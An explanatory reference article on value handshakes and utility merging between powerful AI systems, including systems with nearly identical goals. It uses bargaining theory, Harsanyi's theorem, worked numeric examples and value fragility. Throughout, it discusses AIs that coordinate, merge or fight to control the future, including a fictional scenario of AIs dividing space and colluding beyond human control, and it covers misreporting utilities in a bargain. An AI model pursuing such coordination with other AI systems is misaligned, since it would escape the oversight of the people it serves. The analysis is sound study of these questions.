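# Utility merging and value handshakes between AI systems with nearly identical goals

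## What is a value handshake, and why might AI systems prefer it to fighting?

A value handshake is a proposed agreement between powerful AI systems that have different goals. The systems merge their goals or divide the available resources instead of fighting over who shapes the future. In the fullest form, called utility merging or merger, a single system replaces both and pursues a weighted compromise between their goals. The idea is speculative. Nobody has built two AI systems that could do it, and much of the discussion consists of essays, mailing-list messages and forum debates that borrow from economics and the study of war. The idea is odder when the two goals are already nearly the same, as they might be in systems that started as copies of one trained model.

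### Goals as numbers

This discussion treats a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent prefers the option with the highest expected number. For example, two friends, Mira and Tom, are planning a weekend away together. Mira gives a mountain hut 10 points, a hill town with a museum 7, staying at home 3 and a big city 2. Tom gives the city 10 and the hut 2, and scores the hill town and home the same as Mira does.

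The expected utility of a risky option is the sum of the numbers for its possible results, each multiplied by that result's probability. If Mira sees a 30% chance of rain, and a wet hut is worth nothing to her, the hut's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, no better than the hill town. Each person's numbers describe only that person's choices. Mira could double all of hers without choosing differently, so her 7 can't be meaningfully compared with Tom's 7.

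Without the rain, if the friends quarrel and toss a coin between the hut and the city, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The hill town would have given each of them 7 for certain. The hut, the city and the hill town are all on the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Staying at home and tossing the coin are not on it, because both friends would do better in the hill town.

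*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the same arithmetic to a struggle for power. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, animal welfarists want to end the suffering inside them, and whichever side first controls a general AI gets its way everywhere. If the odds are even, and victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, each side has an expected value of 50. But the welfarists could settle for removing 60% of the suffering animals, choose the ones that ecologists care about least (insects, for example), and keep some copies of everything else. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as winning outright. Both sides would then get 60 for certain.

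The deal works because the two sides care most about different things. On a graph of one side's result against the other's, the frontier of possible deals bulges outward, above the straight line representing gambles in which one side or the other wins everything. Tomasik expects this bulge whenever two sets of values are not exact opposites, though he admits that some agents would rather gamble than take half, because they value twice the resources more than twice as much.

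### From company mergers to paperclips

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an early statement of merger as an option for AI in *trade or merge?*, a July 2008 message to the mailing list SL4. Dai (2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts, and missing good deals because one side knows something the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside a firm serve their own ends instead of the firm's. These losses continue for as long as the company exists.

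Dai thought AI systems could merge by building a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new system would have no private goals. The original AIs would only have to verify, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goal, which seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remained. Minds that cannot merge in this way could each rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check the result. But Dai recognised that once only two blocs are left, there is no third party to do the checking.

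Ten years later the blogger Scott Alexander described the idea as a "values handshake" in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an essay published on April Fools' Day that combines several strange ideas into a half-joking argument for the existence of God. The handshake makes sense without the other ideas. In his example, humans build an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that turns everything into thumbtacks. The two AIs expand until they meet.

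Alexander lists four drawbacks of fighting. Either side may lose and disappear. Both must divert resources from paperclips or thumbtacks to weapons. The winner may be so weakened that a third party destroys it. And the loser may have a scorched-earth strategy available, possibly as extreme as destroying the universe. He adds that two superintelligences might both be able to predict who would win and how, which would make the war unnecessary. So if the paperclip system has a 60% chance of victory, and both sides know it, both might replace their own programming with that of an agreed "child" system that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander doesn't settle how to set the ratio, which could follow strength or the odds of victory "or whatever". He also doesn't specify whether 60–40 is the ratio of goods produced or of the weights the child system gives the two goals, and these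 ratios can differ.

Dai returned to merging in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he presented it as one example of a broader claim, that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. By then he was more interested in what this would mean for law and for human control over AI.

A 2023 forum question, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, points out that future AIs may well have no explicit utility function. In that case, proposing to merge two of them is not much better than proposing to merge the utility functions of two people. The question also compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. This objection is especially serious for Dai's version, because his case for merger over trade depends on easy verification. Developers train today's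 leading systems as neural networks, and nobody wrote those systems' goals, if they have any, in code.

### Trade, division and merger

In a trade, both systems keep their goals and their assets and exchange particular things. Each new exchange needs a new bargain, with the costs that Dai listed. In a division, the systems draw a border and each does what it likes on its own side. They bargain once, but each has to watch the border for as long as the other could cross it. A merger has no border, because the same goal governs all the resources. The remaining difficulty is setting it up, since the parties must agree on the goal and make sure that the new system has it.

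*The Hour I First Believed* offers two reasons to prefer merger to an even split of the universe. A merged system faces outside threats as one party, and it can put each resource to its best use without trading. As an example invented for this report, suppose one system wants paperclips, the other wants thumbtacks, and there are two mines with 100 tonnes of ore each. A tonne from the north mine makes 10 boxes of paperclips or 4 of thumbtacks, and a tonne from the south mine makes 4 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If the systems split each mine evenly, each gets 50 × 10 + 50 × 4 = 700 boxes of what it wants. If all the northern ore goes to paperclips and all the southern ore to thumbtacks, each gets 1,000.

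A merged system would find the second plan at once, but two traders could get the same result by swapping ore, and two negotiators could get it by drawing the border between the mines instead of through them. Merger can't reach any outcome that ideal trade couldn't, but it avoids haggling, policing and missed deals. Its advantage over the other arrangements is therefore only as large as the losses from those problems, minus the resources needed to set up the merger.

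Real proposals don't always fit one category. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, two AIs with different goals form "something akin to a 'corporate merger'". They run hundreds of thousands of instances of both systems as one interdependent organisation, so that neither can seize power alone. Their goals stay separate, so they merge their operations but not their utility functions. Later, these two and a third AI divide outer space 50/25/25 and jointly design a new AI to enforce the treaty. They divide resources, but they rely on the kind of jointly built system that Dai had in mind for mergers. The scenario's author took the enforcer from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group. He tried an ending without it, ran into problems, and admits that he can't tell whether this reflects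 a feature of reality or a lack of imagination.

### Why a foreseeable fight leaves room for a deal

In political science, Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives a more detailed version of Alexander's remark that a predictable war is pointless. Because war destroys lives and resources, both sides would have done better to adopt the eventual settlement at the start, without fighting. A good explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from finding such a bargain, and Fearon complains that most explanations don't.

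In his model, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide in any proportion, such as territory, and *x* is A's share. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything otherwise. Whoever wins, A loses value *a* from fighting and B loses *b*, on a scale where the whole prize is worth 1. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from war, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. If neither side minds risk, A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting, and B prefers any split that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer every *x* between those two numbers to war. This bargaining range has width *a* + *b*, the total value lost by fighting.

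In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Alternatively, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning the full amount. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, so both are better off with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31. The $30 is each player's disagreement point, which is the payoff they expect if they don't reach an agreement. If the players dislike risk, they prefer an even wider range of splits to fighting.

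The result assumes that (1) there is a true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently, (2) neither side is risk-seeking, and (3) the stakes are divisible. Fearon considers all three assumptions mild, so he has to explain why wars happen at all. He finds two explanations convincing and a third only partly convincing.

One good explanation for why rational parties fight is that they have private information and a motive to lie about it. If both players in the $100 game are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Rational players should correct this by sharing what they know, but each gains from looking stronger than it is, so the other discounts what it hears. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty.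 Japan knew things about its own army that Russia did not. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and revealing enough of the war plan to be convincing might have ruined the plan.

Commitment problems are the other good answer, and they can arise even between parties that know everything about each other. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. A similar problem arises when one side is growing stronger. It would gladly promise to limit its demands later, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. On Fearon's account, the weakening side may then attack early because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears invasion.

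Fearon finds indivisible stakes a less convincing explanation for war. Only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain, but states can still offer money, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. When a dispute looks indivisible, he suspects that something else, often domestic politics, is keeping the parties from reaching such a deal.

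Handshakes seem to address some problems on this list better than others. Superintelligent forecasting, if it came, would help with private information, at least where neither side could hide its strength from the other. It would not help with the gunslingers' problem. Alexander assumes that problem away when he writes of "superintelligences that trusted each other", and the AI Futures Project scenario relies on a worldwide shutdown of most AI computing to keep the peace until its enforcer is ready. Merger does have one advantage here. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. Two systems that hand everything to a common successor give up all of theirs, so neither keeps an army with which to break the deal later. The main danger is during the handover, when one side might hold something back, so the proposals rely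 on both sides monitoring the successor's construction.

### When the goals are almost the same

All of these examples involve parties who want very different things. Systems of common lineage, which are copied or further trained from the same model, might have more similar goals. For example, a company could adapt one model for two customers, and the two versions might end up with goals that differ only slightly.

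An example with numbers invented for this reference shows how much this changes. Each system rates a world run by itself at 100 and a world run by its sibling at 98, and the even odds and the loss of 20 from fighting are the same as in Fearon's game. Fighting is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 98 − 20 = 79, while giving up without a struggle is worth 98, so each system has reason not to fight even without a treaty. Fearon's model leads to the same conclusion because it measures the damage of war relative to what the winner stands to gain. Damage of 20 against a prize of 2 is 10 on his scale, where the entire prize counts as 1. The bargaining range then includes every possible division, even complete surrender by either side.

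Similar goals make a merger easy to accept, but they also leave little to gain from it. In the same example, even the best conceivable merger would give a system at most 100 points, 2 more than it gets by letting its sibling have everything. If each side would lose more than 2 points by designing and checking a joint successor, each would do better to give way.

This argument depends on the figure of 98, which there are reasons to doubt. The value fragility claim is that when two systems optimise slightly different values very hard, each produces an outcome that is nearly worthless by the other's values. If that is right, the sibling's world might be worth 5 instead of 98. Also, two exact copies of a system whose goal is that *it* be in charge are rivals, even though their goals are worded identically. Two systems have nearly identical goals in the sense needed here only if they rank states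 of the whole world in nearly the same way.

The systems also might not know how similar their goals are. In *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the earlier scenario, Gatlen argues that an advanced AI might fear that its own direct successor would be misaligned, and might hold back work on it until it had solid guarantees. An AI that doubts a system it is building itself has at least as much reason to doubt a related system that someone else has trained further.

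As two systems' goals become more similar, a merger between them prevents less damage and adds less gain. The effort of negotiating the merger and checking that it is real may also shrink, or may hardly change. Whether such systems have any use for a value handshake depends on whether the benefits or the effort shrinks faster.

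## What goal would the merged system pursue?

In Dai's proposal, the new system maximises a weighted average of the two original utility functions. If U1 and U2 are the two parties' utility functions, the merged utility function is

*w* × U1 + (1 − *w*) × U2

where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. At *w* = 1 only the first party's goal counts, and at *w* = 0 only the second's. This isn't the only way to combine two goals. Parties who worry about unfair treatment might prefer a system that maximises the smaller of the two utilities, or one that adds a bonus for equal results. The case for the weighted sum rests on two theorems that reach it from different starting points.

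### From lotteries to a weighted sum

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves one of these theorems for a machine that acts on behalf of two people, companies or states. The machine follows a policy, a plan for what to do in every situation it might meet. Each policy gives each party some expected utility, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph with the first party's utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis.

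For Mira and Tom's weekend, the points are the hut at (10, 2), the hill town at (7, 7), the city at (2, 10) and home at (3, 3). If the friends toss a coin between the hut and the hill town, Mira expects 8.5 and Tom expects 4.5. That point is halfway along the straight line between the two options, and the friends can reach any other point on the line by changing the odds. The same is true of any two policies, provided the machine may pick one at random at the start and then stick to it. The region of attainable points is therefore convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so its edge has no dents.

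If a point is on the Pareto frontier, as the hill town is, no attainable point is better for one friend and no worse for the other. Such improvements would lie above it, to its right, or both. The attainable region and this region of improvements are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line can separate them. Here the line passes through the hill town at (7, 7), with every attainable point on or below it. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut through the region of improvements, so its equation has the form *w* × U1 + (1 − *w*) × U2 = *c*, with *w* between 0 and 1. Every attainable point has a weighted sum of at most *c*, and the hill town has exactly *c*, so the hill town maximises the weighted sum for that *w*.

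In this example, *w* = 0.5 works. The hill town scores 7, the hut and the city score 6 each, and home scores 3. Any *w* between 0.375 and 0.625 also gives the hill town the highest score. At exactly 0.625, the hut ties with the hill town, and so does every lottery between the two.

The reverse also holds when both weights are above zero. A policy that maximises the weighted sum must be on the frontier, because any change that helped one party without hurting the other would raise the sum. Critch and Russell state this for weights of zero too, but it can fail there. A machine that gave Tom no weight would rank (10, 2) and (10, 0) equally, so it might choose the one that is worse for him, though nobody would join a merger that gave their goals no weight.

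### Harsanyi's theorem

The other theorem comes from ethics. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued that a measure of a society's welfare should be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His proof works for any agent, including a machine, that has to combine the preferences of others.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates the theorem for artificial agents. The parties and the merged system must all satisfy four axioms of rational choice, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

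- **Asymmetry:** an agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A.
- **Negative transitivity:** an agent that doesn't prefer A to B, and doesn't prefer B to C, doesn't prefer A to C.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in A's place.
- **Continuity:** if an agent ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

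An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when it maximises the expected value of some utility function. One further axiom, Pareto indifference, requires the merged system to be indifferent between two options whenever every party is. These assumptions imply that the merged system's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant that never affects its choices.

The core of the proof starts with two options that give the parties the same pair of expected utilities. Both parties are indifferent between these options, so the merged system must rate them equally. Its rating of an option therefore depends only on the parties' expected utilities. In any half-and-half mix of two options, each party's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities from the two, and the same is true of the merged system. Any function that preserves averages in this way is a constant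 plus a weighted sum of its inputs, here the parties' expected utilities.

Nothing so far rules out negative weights. Pitis deliberately chose the weak axiom so that a group could count a sociopath's wishes against him. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi also used an indifference version of the axiom in 1955. No AI would agree to have its goal count negatively, so a merger needs the stronger condition Diffractor gives in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*: if every party rates one option at least as highly as another, the merged system must too. This rules out negative weights, but making the weights equal takes an extra assumption, as *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains.

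Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recall that the economist Amartya Sen later dismissed Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics. A utility function that describes choices between lotteries need not measure how well anyone's life is going, which is a problem for a theory of the good society. It is less of a problem for two AI systems that want a contract, because they only need those functions to represent what each would choose. Harsanyi's theorem also requires the parties to agree about probabilities, which is a more serious restriction for the two systems, since fixed weights can fail when they disagree.

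### One choice or many

Harsanyi assumes that the merged system has coherent preferences of its own, while the frontier argument requires only that the parties dislike waste. The frontier argument therefore gives two systems a better reason to build a maximiser in the first place. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post that credits the argument to Stuart Armstrong, uses it to persuade people torn between several values to settle on a weighted sum of them.

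But the frontier argument only attaches a weight to an outcome that someone has already chosen, and a different choice may need a different weight. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* points out that a decision procedure can pick an efficient outcome every time even if no single weighted sum fits all its choices.

For example, using numbers invented for this report, a merged system might always maximise the smaller of the two utilities. Given a choice between (4, 4) and (10, 3), it takes (4, 4), which a weighted sum would do only if *w*, the weight on the first utility, were at most 1/7. Given a choice between (4, 4) and (3, 10), it takes (4, 4) again, which requires a *w* of at least 6/7. Neither choice is wasteful by itself, but no single weight produces both.

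Armstrong proposes judging all the choices together, before anyone knows which will come up. If the two problems in the example are equally likely, the cautious system gives each party 4 whatever happens. A system with *w* fixed at 0.5 chooses (10, 3) in one case and (3, 10) in the other, so each party expects 6.5. Both should want to fix the weight in advance and ignore fairness in individual cases. Armstrong adds a rule for breaking ties when several outcomes have the same weighted sum, though he expects such ties to be rare.

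The same commenter also asks why anyone would work out a fair deal, calculate the weights that match it, and then build a machine that derives the same deal from them. For a single decision this would be pointless, because the parties could just carry out the deal. The weights are useful because a merged system would keep facing new decisions, and the parties can't agree on an answer to each one in advance. But they have to choose the weights based on the decisions they expect, so Armstrong's argument depends on how accurate those expectations are.

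### Why equal weights mean little by themselves

As Pitis notes, the axioms don't fix the scale or starting point of a utility function, so Mira could double all her numbers or add 42 to them. Adding a constant doesn't affect the merger, since it raises every option's weighted sum by the same amount, but doubling her numbers gives her preferences twice the weight in that sum and can change which option comes out ahead.

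With doubled numbers, Mira gives the hut 20 and the hill town 14, while Tom still gives them 2 and 7. At equal weights the hut now scores 11 and the hill town 10.5, so the friends would go to the hut, although neither has changed their mind. Reducing Mira's weight from 1/2 to 1/3 puts the hill town ahead again, with about 9.3 to the hut's 8. In general, if someone multiplies U1 by a positive number *k*, changing its weight from *w* to *w* / (*w* + *k*(1 − *w*)) keeps every choice the same.

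The weight therefore converts one party's units into the other's, like an exchange rate, and also reflects how much influence each party has. We can't tell each party's influence from the weight without knowing the units. An agreement to merge "fifty-fifty" is incomplete until the parties also agree on their scales, for example by giving 0 to each side's worst outcome and 10 to its best.

Choosing the scales and weights is a bargaining problem that neither theorem solves. *Gains from trade*, another forum post, describes an attempt at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to find one correct way to merge competing goals or moral theories. A weighted sum seemed clearly right to the people involved, but every method of setting the weights had problems.

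If two systems' utility functions differ only in scale and zero point, every positive weighting of the two leads to the same choices.

### Bulging and flat frontiers

How much the exact weight matters depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose two AIs can reach three outcomes, or any lottery between them. The first outcome is worth 10 to the first AI and 0 to the second, the second outcome reverses those values, and the third is a compromise worth 7 to each. If the merged system gives weight *w* to the first AI's utility and 1 − *w* to the second's, the two extremes score 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*), while the compromise always scores 7. The merged system therefore chooses the compromise for any *w* between 0.3 and 0.7.

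If the compromise is worth only 5 to each, the frontier is a straight line between the extremes. The compromise then scores 5 at every weight *w*, and one of the extremes scores higher unless *w* is exactly 0.5. The table, calculated for this report, lists the weighted sums for (10, 0), the compromise, and (0, 10), in that order.

| Weight *w* | Sums if the compromise is (7, 7) | Choice | Sums if the compromise is (5, 5) | Choice |
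|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2, 7, 8 | (0, 10) | 2, 5, 8 | (0, 10) |
| 0.49 | 4.9, 7, 5.1 | (7, 7) | 4.9, 5, 5.1 | (0, 10) |
| 0.5 | 5, 7, 5 | (7, 7) | 5, 5, 5 | any |
| 0.51 | 5.1, 7, 4.9 | (7, 7) | 5.1, 5, 4.9 | (10, 0) |
| 0.8 | 8, 7, 2 | (10, 0) | 8, 5, 2 | (10, 0) |

A flat frontier arises when two sides divide something that both value linearly. If each side's utility is ten times its share of the resources, half the resources are worth 5. If utility instead grows with the square root of the share, so that early gains matter more than later ones, half the resources are worth about 7.1 and the frontier is a quarter circle. On that curve, a small change in the weight changes the outcome only slightly.

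Weighting the two goals 60–40 is not enough to produce the 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks in Alexander's agreement. Suppose the child system uses those weights and each side rates complete control at 10. If the square-root rule describes both goals, the system will give about 69% of the resources to paperclips and 31% to thumbtacks. If both goals are linear and the two products take the same resources to make, it will make only paperclips.

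Linear goals don't always produce a flat frontier, though. In the two-mine example, one side could have 1,400 boxes and the other none, or each could have 1,000. These options are in almost the same proportions as (10, 0) and (7, 7), and the merged system would choose the compromise of 1,000 each for any *w* between 2/7 and 5/7. The frontier bulges because each mine is better suited to one of the products.

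### The dispute over the cake

Forum debates about merging illustrate the flat frontier with Alice and Bob, who both want cake and value it linearly. Critics of building a joint agent to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities argue that every choice of weights is bad. If one of them has more weight, that person gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cake, so the slightest outside incentive could decide it. Alice and Bob would like an agent with respect for both of them built in, and the critics argue that a weighted sum can't include this.

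Such respect is hard to add under Harsanyi's axioms. Suppose Alice expects the same utility from half the cake as from a coin toss for the whole cake, and so does Bob. Pareto indifference, one of the axioms, then requires the joint agent to be indifferent too, so it can't prefer sharing even slightly.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that the wish for equality should give way. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would have on fuller reflection.) The post calls the intuition that there should be "a term for equality or something" untrustworthy, because people's sense of how to distribute good things does not show how to distribute utility in the technical sense. That seems right for the cake, because most people imagine an Alice who would much rather have half a cake for certain than risk getting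 none, which means her utility is not linear in cake. Sharing already gives her more utility than the toss, so a weighted sum accounts for her preference without an extra term.

Defenders of the weighted sum have other replies, such as choosing the weights at random. Alice and Bob draw lots to decide whose goal gets the larger weight, then build an ordinary maximiser. Before the draw, each expects half the cake on average, which they value as much as a guaranteed half. More generally, the parties would bargain over the probability of each possible weighting, which would let them reach any point on a flat stretch of the frontier.

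If Alice and Bob toss a coin before they build the merged agent, the agent has a single fixed goal. Critics object that a maximiser can't prefer a lottery to the better of its two prizes, and that Harsanyi's theorem calls for one weighted sum, not a lottery over several, but these objections have little force against a toss at the start. Critch and Russell's proof explicitly allows a policy that begins with a random choice. At equal weights, tossing for the cake scores as well as sharing it, so a maximiser has no reason to avoid the toss. The more practical complaint is that the toss gives one side permanent priority, so the loser has a reason to break the deal.

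Another reply is to keep the weights equal and give all the cake to whoever's kind can be made in greater number. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a day's baking can produce either 12 cakes for one of them or 10 for the other, and that Alice and Bob are equally likely to be the one who could get 12. If they split the day, each expects 5.5 cakes. If the whole day goes to the one who could get 12, each expects 6. One of them will end up with nothing, but if they value cake linearly, both should accept this in advance. As in Armstrong's argument, the gain comes from agreeing before they know which of them will benefit.

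Some defenders also doubt that flat frontiers are common. Real agents would care about more than one good, and the value they place on each would seldom be exactly linear. Their frontiers would therefore curve, and one well-chosen weight would produce a compromise without a coin toss.

The critics reply that these solutions fail when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob may have to ask each other what they want, and either could lie. If cost breaks ties, anyone who can make Alice's cakes slightly cheaper to produce can ensure that she gets all the cakes. The critics therefore prefer a joint decision procedure in which each party keeps some say.

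In the three-outcome example, suppose both sides have agreed on equal weights and the first doubles its reported utilities without being caught. On the flat frontier, its favourite outcome now scores 10 against 7.5 for the compromise, so the merged system chooses that favourite. On the bulging frontier, the same lie gains it nothing, because the compromise scores 10.5 and its favourite scores 10. It would have to exaggerate by a factor of more than 7/3 to get its favourite outcome. The bulge therefore protects the parties against small errors and lies, but not against large ones.

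It also doesn't protect them against surprises. If the merged system with equal weights later discovers a way to reach (20, 0), it will abandon the (7, 7) compromise, because the new option scores 10 and the compromise scores only 7. Armstrong would say that both sides gain from such a rule, since either might have been the one to benefit. That is a good answer if they considered the possibility beforehand and thought each side was equally likely to benefit. If nobody foresaw the discovery, the second party got nothing in return for the risk it took.

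Exact copies that each want to be in charge face the cake problem in its purest form. If both want the same kind of world and don't mind which of them runs it, they have nothing to divide. The Pareto frontier is then a single point, and any choice of weights selects it.

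## How much does each side lose when the goals are nearly identical?

If two systems want exactly the same world, neither loses anything by merging. If their ideal outcomes differ slightly, the Pareto frontier is a short curve rather than a single point, and how much each side loses in a compromise depends on how quickly its utility falls as the outcome moves away from its ideal.

### Two targets close together

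As an example worked out for this report, two systems, A and B, share a greenhouse whose heater can hold any temperature from 20°C to 30°C. A wants 20°C and B wants 21°C. Let *x* be the number of degrees above 20, divided by ten, so A's ideal is *x* = 0 and B's is *x* = *d*, with *d* = 0.1. Their utility functions are

UA = 1 − *x*²

UB = 1 − (*x* − *d*)²

Each system rates its own ideal at 1, and A rates 30°C at 0. A merged system with weight *w* on A's goal maximises *w*(1 − *x*²) + (1 − *w*)(1 − (*x* − *d*)²). This sum is highest where its slope, −2*wx* − 2(1 − *w*)(*x* − *d*), is zero, which is at *x* = (1 − *w*)*d*. With equal weights, the merged system holds the greenhouse at 20.5°C.

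A then loses (1 − *w*)²*d*² compared with its ideal, and B loses *w*²*d*². At equal weights, each loses 0.0025. A would lose 0.01 if B set the temperature alone, and 0.005 on average if they flipped a fair coin to decide who set it. The table gives A's loss for three values of *d*.

| Difference *d* | Merger at equal weights | Fair lottery | B decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (two degrees) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
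| 0.1 (one degree) | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 (a tenth of a degree) | 0.000025 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

Halving the distance between the ideals divides every loss by four, because utility changes little near a rounded peak. But the advantage of merging over the lottery shrinks just as fast. If A would win the lottery with probability *w*, merging instead gains each side *w*(1 − *w*)*d*², which is at most *d*²/4. If building and checking a joint successor lowers each side's utility by 0.001, the merger beats a fair lottery only when the ideals are more than about 0.63 degrees apart. As with the cake, the loser of a lottery would have a reason to break the deal, but it could gain at most *d*² here.

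Whether negotiating and enforcing a merger is worthwhile also depends on how much is at stake. A month of negotiation might be trivial beside a future that lasts billions of years, and a quarter of one per cent of that future could justify a great deal of negotiation. Permanent supervision is harder to justify because the resources it uses also grow with the length of the future.

Merging's advantage over a lottery depends on the rounded peak. If the utilities were 1 − |*x*| and 1 − |*x* − *d*|, the frontier would be flat, like Alice and Bob's. Each side would lose 0.05 at the midpoint, the same as its average loss from a fair lottery, so merging would be no better than a lottery, however close the ideals were.

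### A limit on the loss

A's loss from merging is bounded whatever the shape of the curves. Suppose the parties have fixed the scales of their utility functions, and their ratings of any outcome the merged system could reach differ by at most a small amount ε. Then A loses at most 2(1 − *w*)ε compared with its favourite outcome.

To prove this, let D be the difference UB − UA, which always lies between −ε and ε. The merged utility function *w* × UA + (1 − *w*) × UB is the same as UA + (1 − *w*) × D. Let *a* be A's favourite outcome and *m* the outcome that the merged system chooses. Because *m* maximises the merged utility function,

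UA(*m*) + (1 − *w*) × D(*m*) ≥ UA(*a*) + (1 − *w*) × D(*a*)

and rearranging gives

UA(*a*) − UA(*m*) ≤ (1 − *w*) × (D(*m*) − D(*a*)).

The left side is A's loss. On the right, D(*m*) is at most ε and D(*a*) is at least −ε, so A loses at most 2(1 − *w*)ε. By the same reasoning, B loses at most 2*w*ε.

The proof holds for any number of outcomes and any amount of searching, so the limit is the same for a superintelligent optimiser as for a weak one. Even at *w* = 0, when B decides alone, A loses at most 2ε.

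In general, the limit can't be any lower. If one option is worth 1 to A and 0.99 to B, and another is worth 0.99 to A and 1 to B, an equally weighted system might choose the second, and A would lose 0.01, the full limit. The actual loss is often far smaller. In the greenhouse example, the two utilities differ by 0.19 at 30°C, so the limit on A's loss at equal weights is 0.19, but A actually loses 0.0025.

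### Agreement on ordinary outcomes only

The guarantee covers only outcomes on which the goals are known to be close, and two systems may have compared their goals on only a small sample of what they will be able to do. Suppose systems A and B have three options. An ordinary one is worth 10 to both, one extreme is worth 100 to A and 0 to B, and the opposite extreme is worth 0 to A and 100 to B.

While only the ordinary option is available, the two systems agree and ε is 0. If better technology then makes the extremes possible, ε rises to 100, although neither system's goal has changed.

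At equal weights, the ordinary option scores 10 and each extreme scores 50. The merged system therefore picks an extreme, and one side ends up with less than it had before the new technology. Changing the weights doesn't help, since one of the extremes always scores at least 50. The parties could toss a coin between the extremes, which gives each an expected value of 50. Both should prefer that to the ordinary option, but each still expects to lose half of what it would get from its preferred extreme.

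*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a forum post about a mathematical model of slightly wrong AI goals, presents a similar view of the guarantee. It says that limiting the largest difference between two goals excludes the worst outcomes as the limit shrinks, but expresses doubt that anyone could establish such a limit in practice, because a change confined to one tiny region of outcomes can alter the largest difference drastically.

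### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2009 that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless human values shaped it in detail. He called value fragile because losing one part of it could ruin the rest. Without boredom, an optimiser might replay a single ideal experience forever, and without concern for consciousness, it might build a busy civilisation in which nobody felt anything. Yudkowsky claimed that several different omissions would each destroy nearly all the value, though not that every omission would.

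In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that if a slight error in copying human values into an AI produces a worthless future, slight differences between two people's values should have the same effect. He imagines classical utilitarians, who want as much pleasure as possible, splitting into two camps that define the best pleasure slightly differently. One camp would fill the universe with "hedonium-1" and the other with "hedonium-2", and each might regard the other's universe as no better than one full of paperclips. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many people would make a future much better than paperclips, and he is partly warning readers where the abstract argument leads.

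The two camps resemble AI systems of common lineage more closely than paperclips and thumbtacks do, since they share almost everything except one definition. If fragility holds for such a pair, there is again a case for a handshake. In the earlier example of two sibling systems, each rated the other's world at 98 out of 100, so giving way was better than fighting. If each rates the other's world at 5, giving way is worth 5, while an even fight that uses up 20 points of value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 − 20 = 32.5. Fighting is then better than giving way, and the siblings have as much to bargain over as strangers do.

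The main argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it used to track once someone optimises for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, distinguishes several ways this can happen. In regressional Goodhart, the measure was never perfectly correlated with the goal. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will miss some good players and get some bad ones. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation existed. A coach who searched the whole world for the tallest person might find someone who is tall because of an illness and can barely run.

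Carlsmith reconstructs the argument for fragility from the extremal version of Goodhart's law. Two slightly different utility functions can be correlated within a limited set of options, but a very powerful optimiser searches a far larger set, where the correlation breaks down. A then can't infer anything about an outcome's value to A from the fact that it is the best possible outcome for B. A should therefore expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is close to worthless for most goals.

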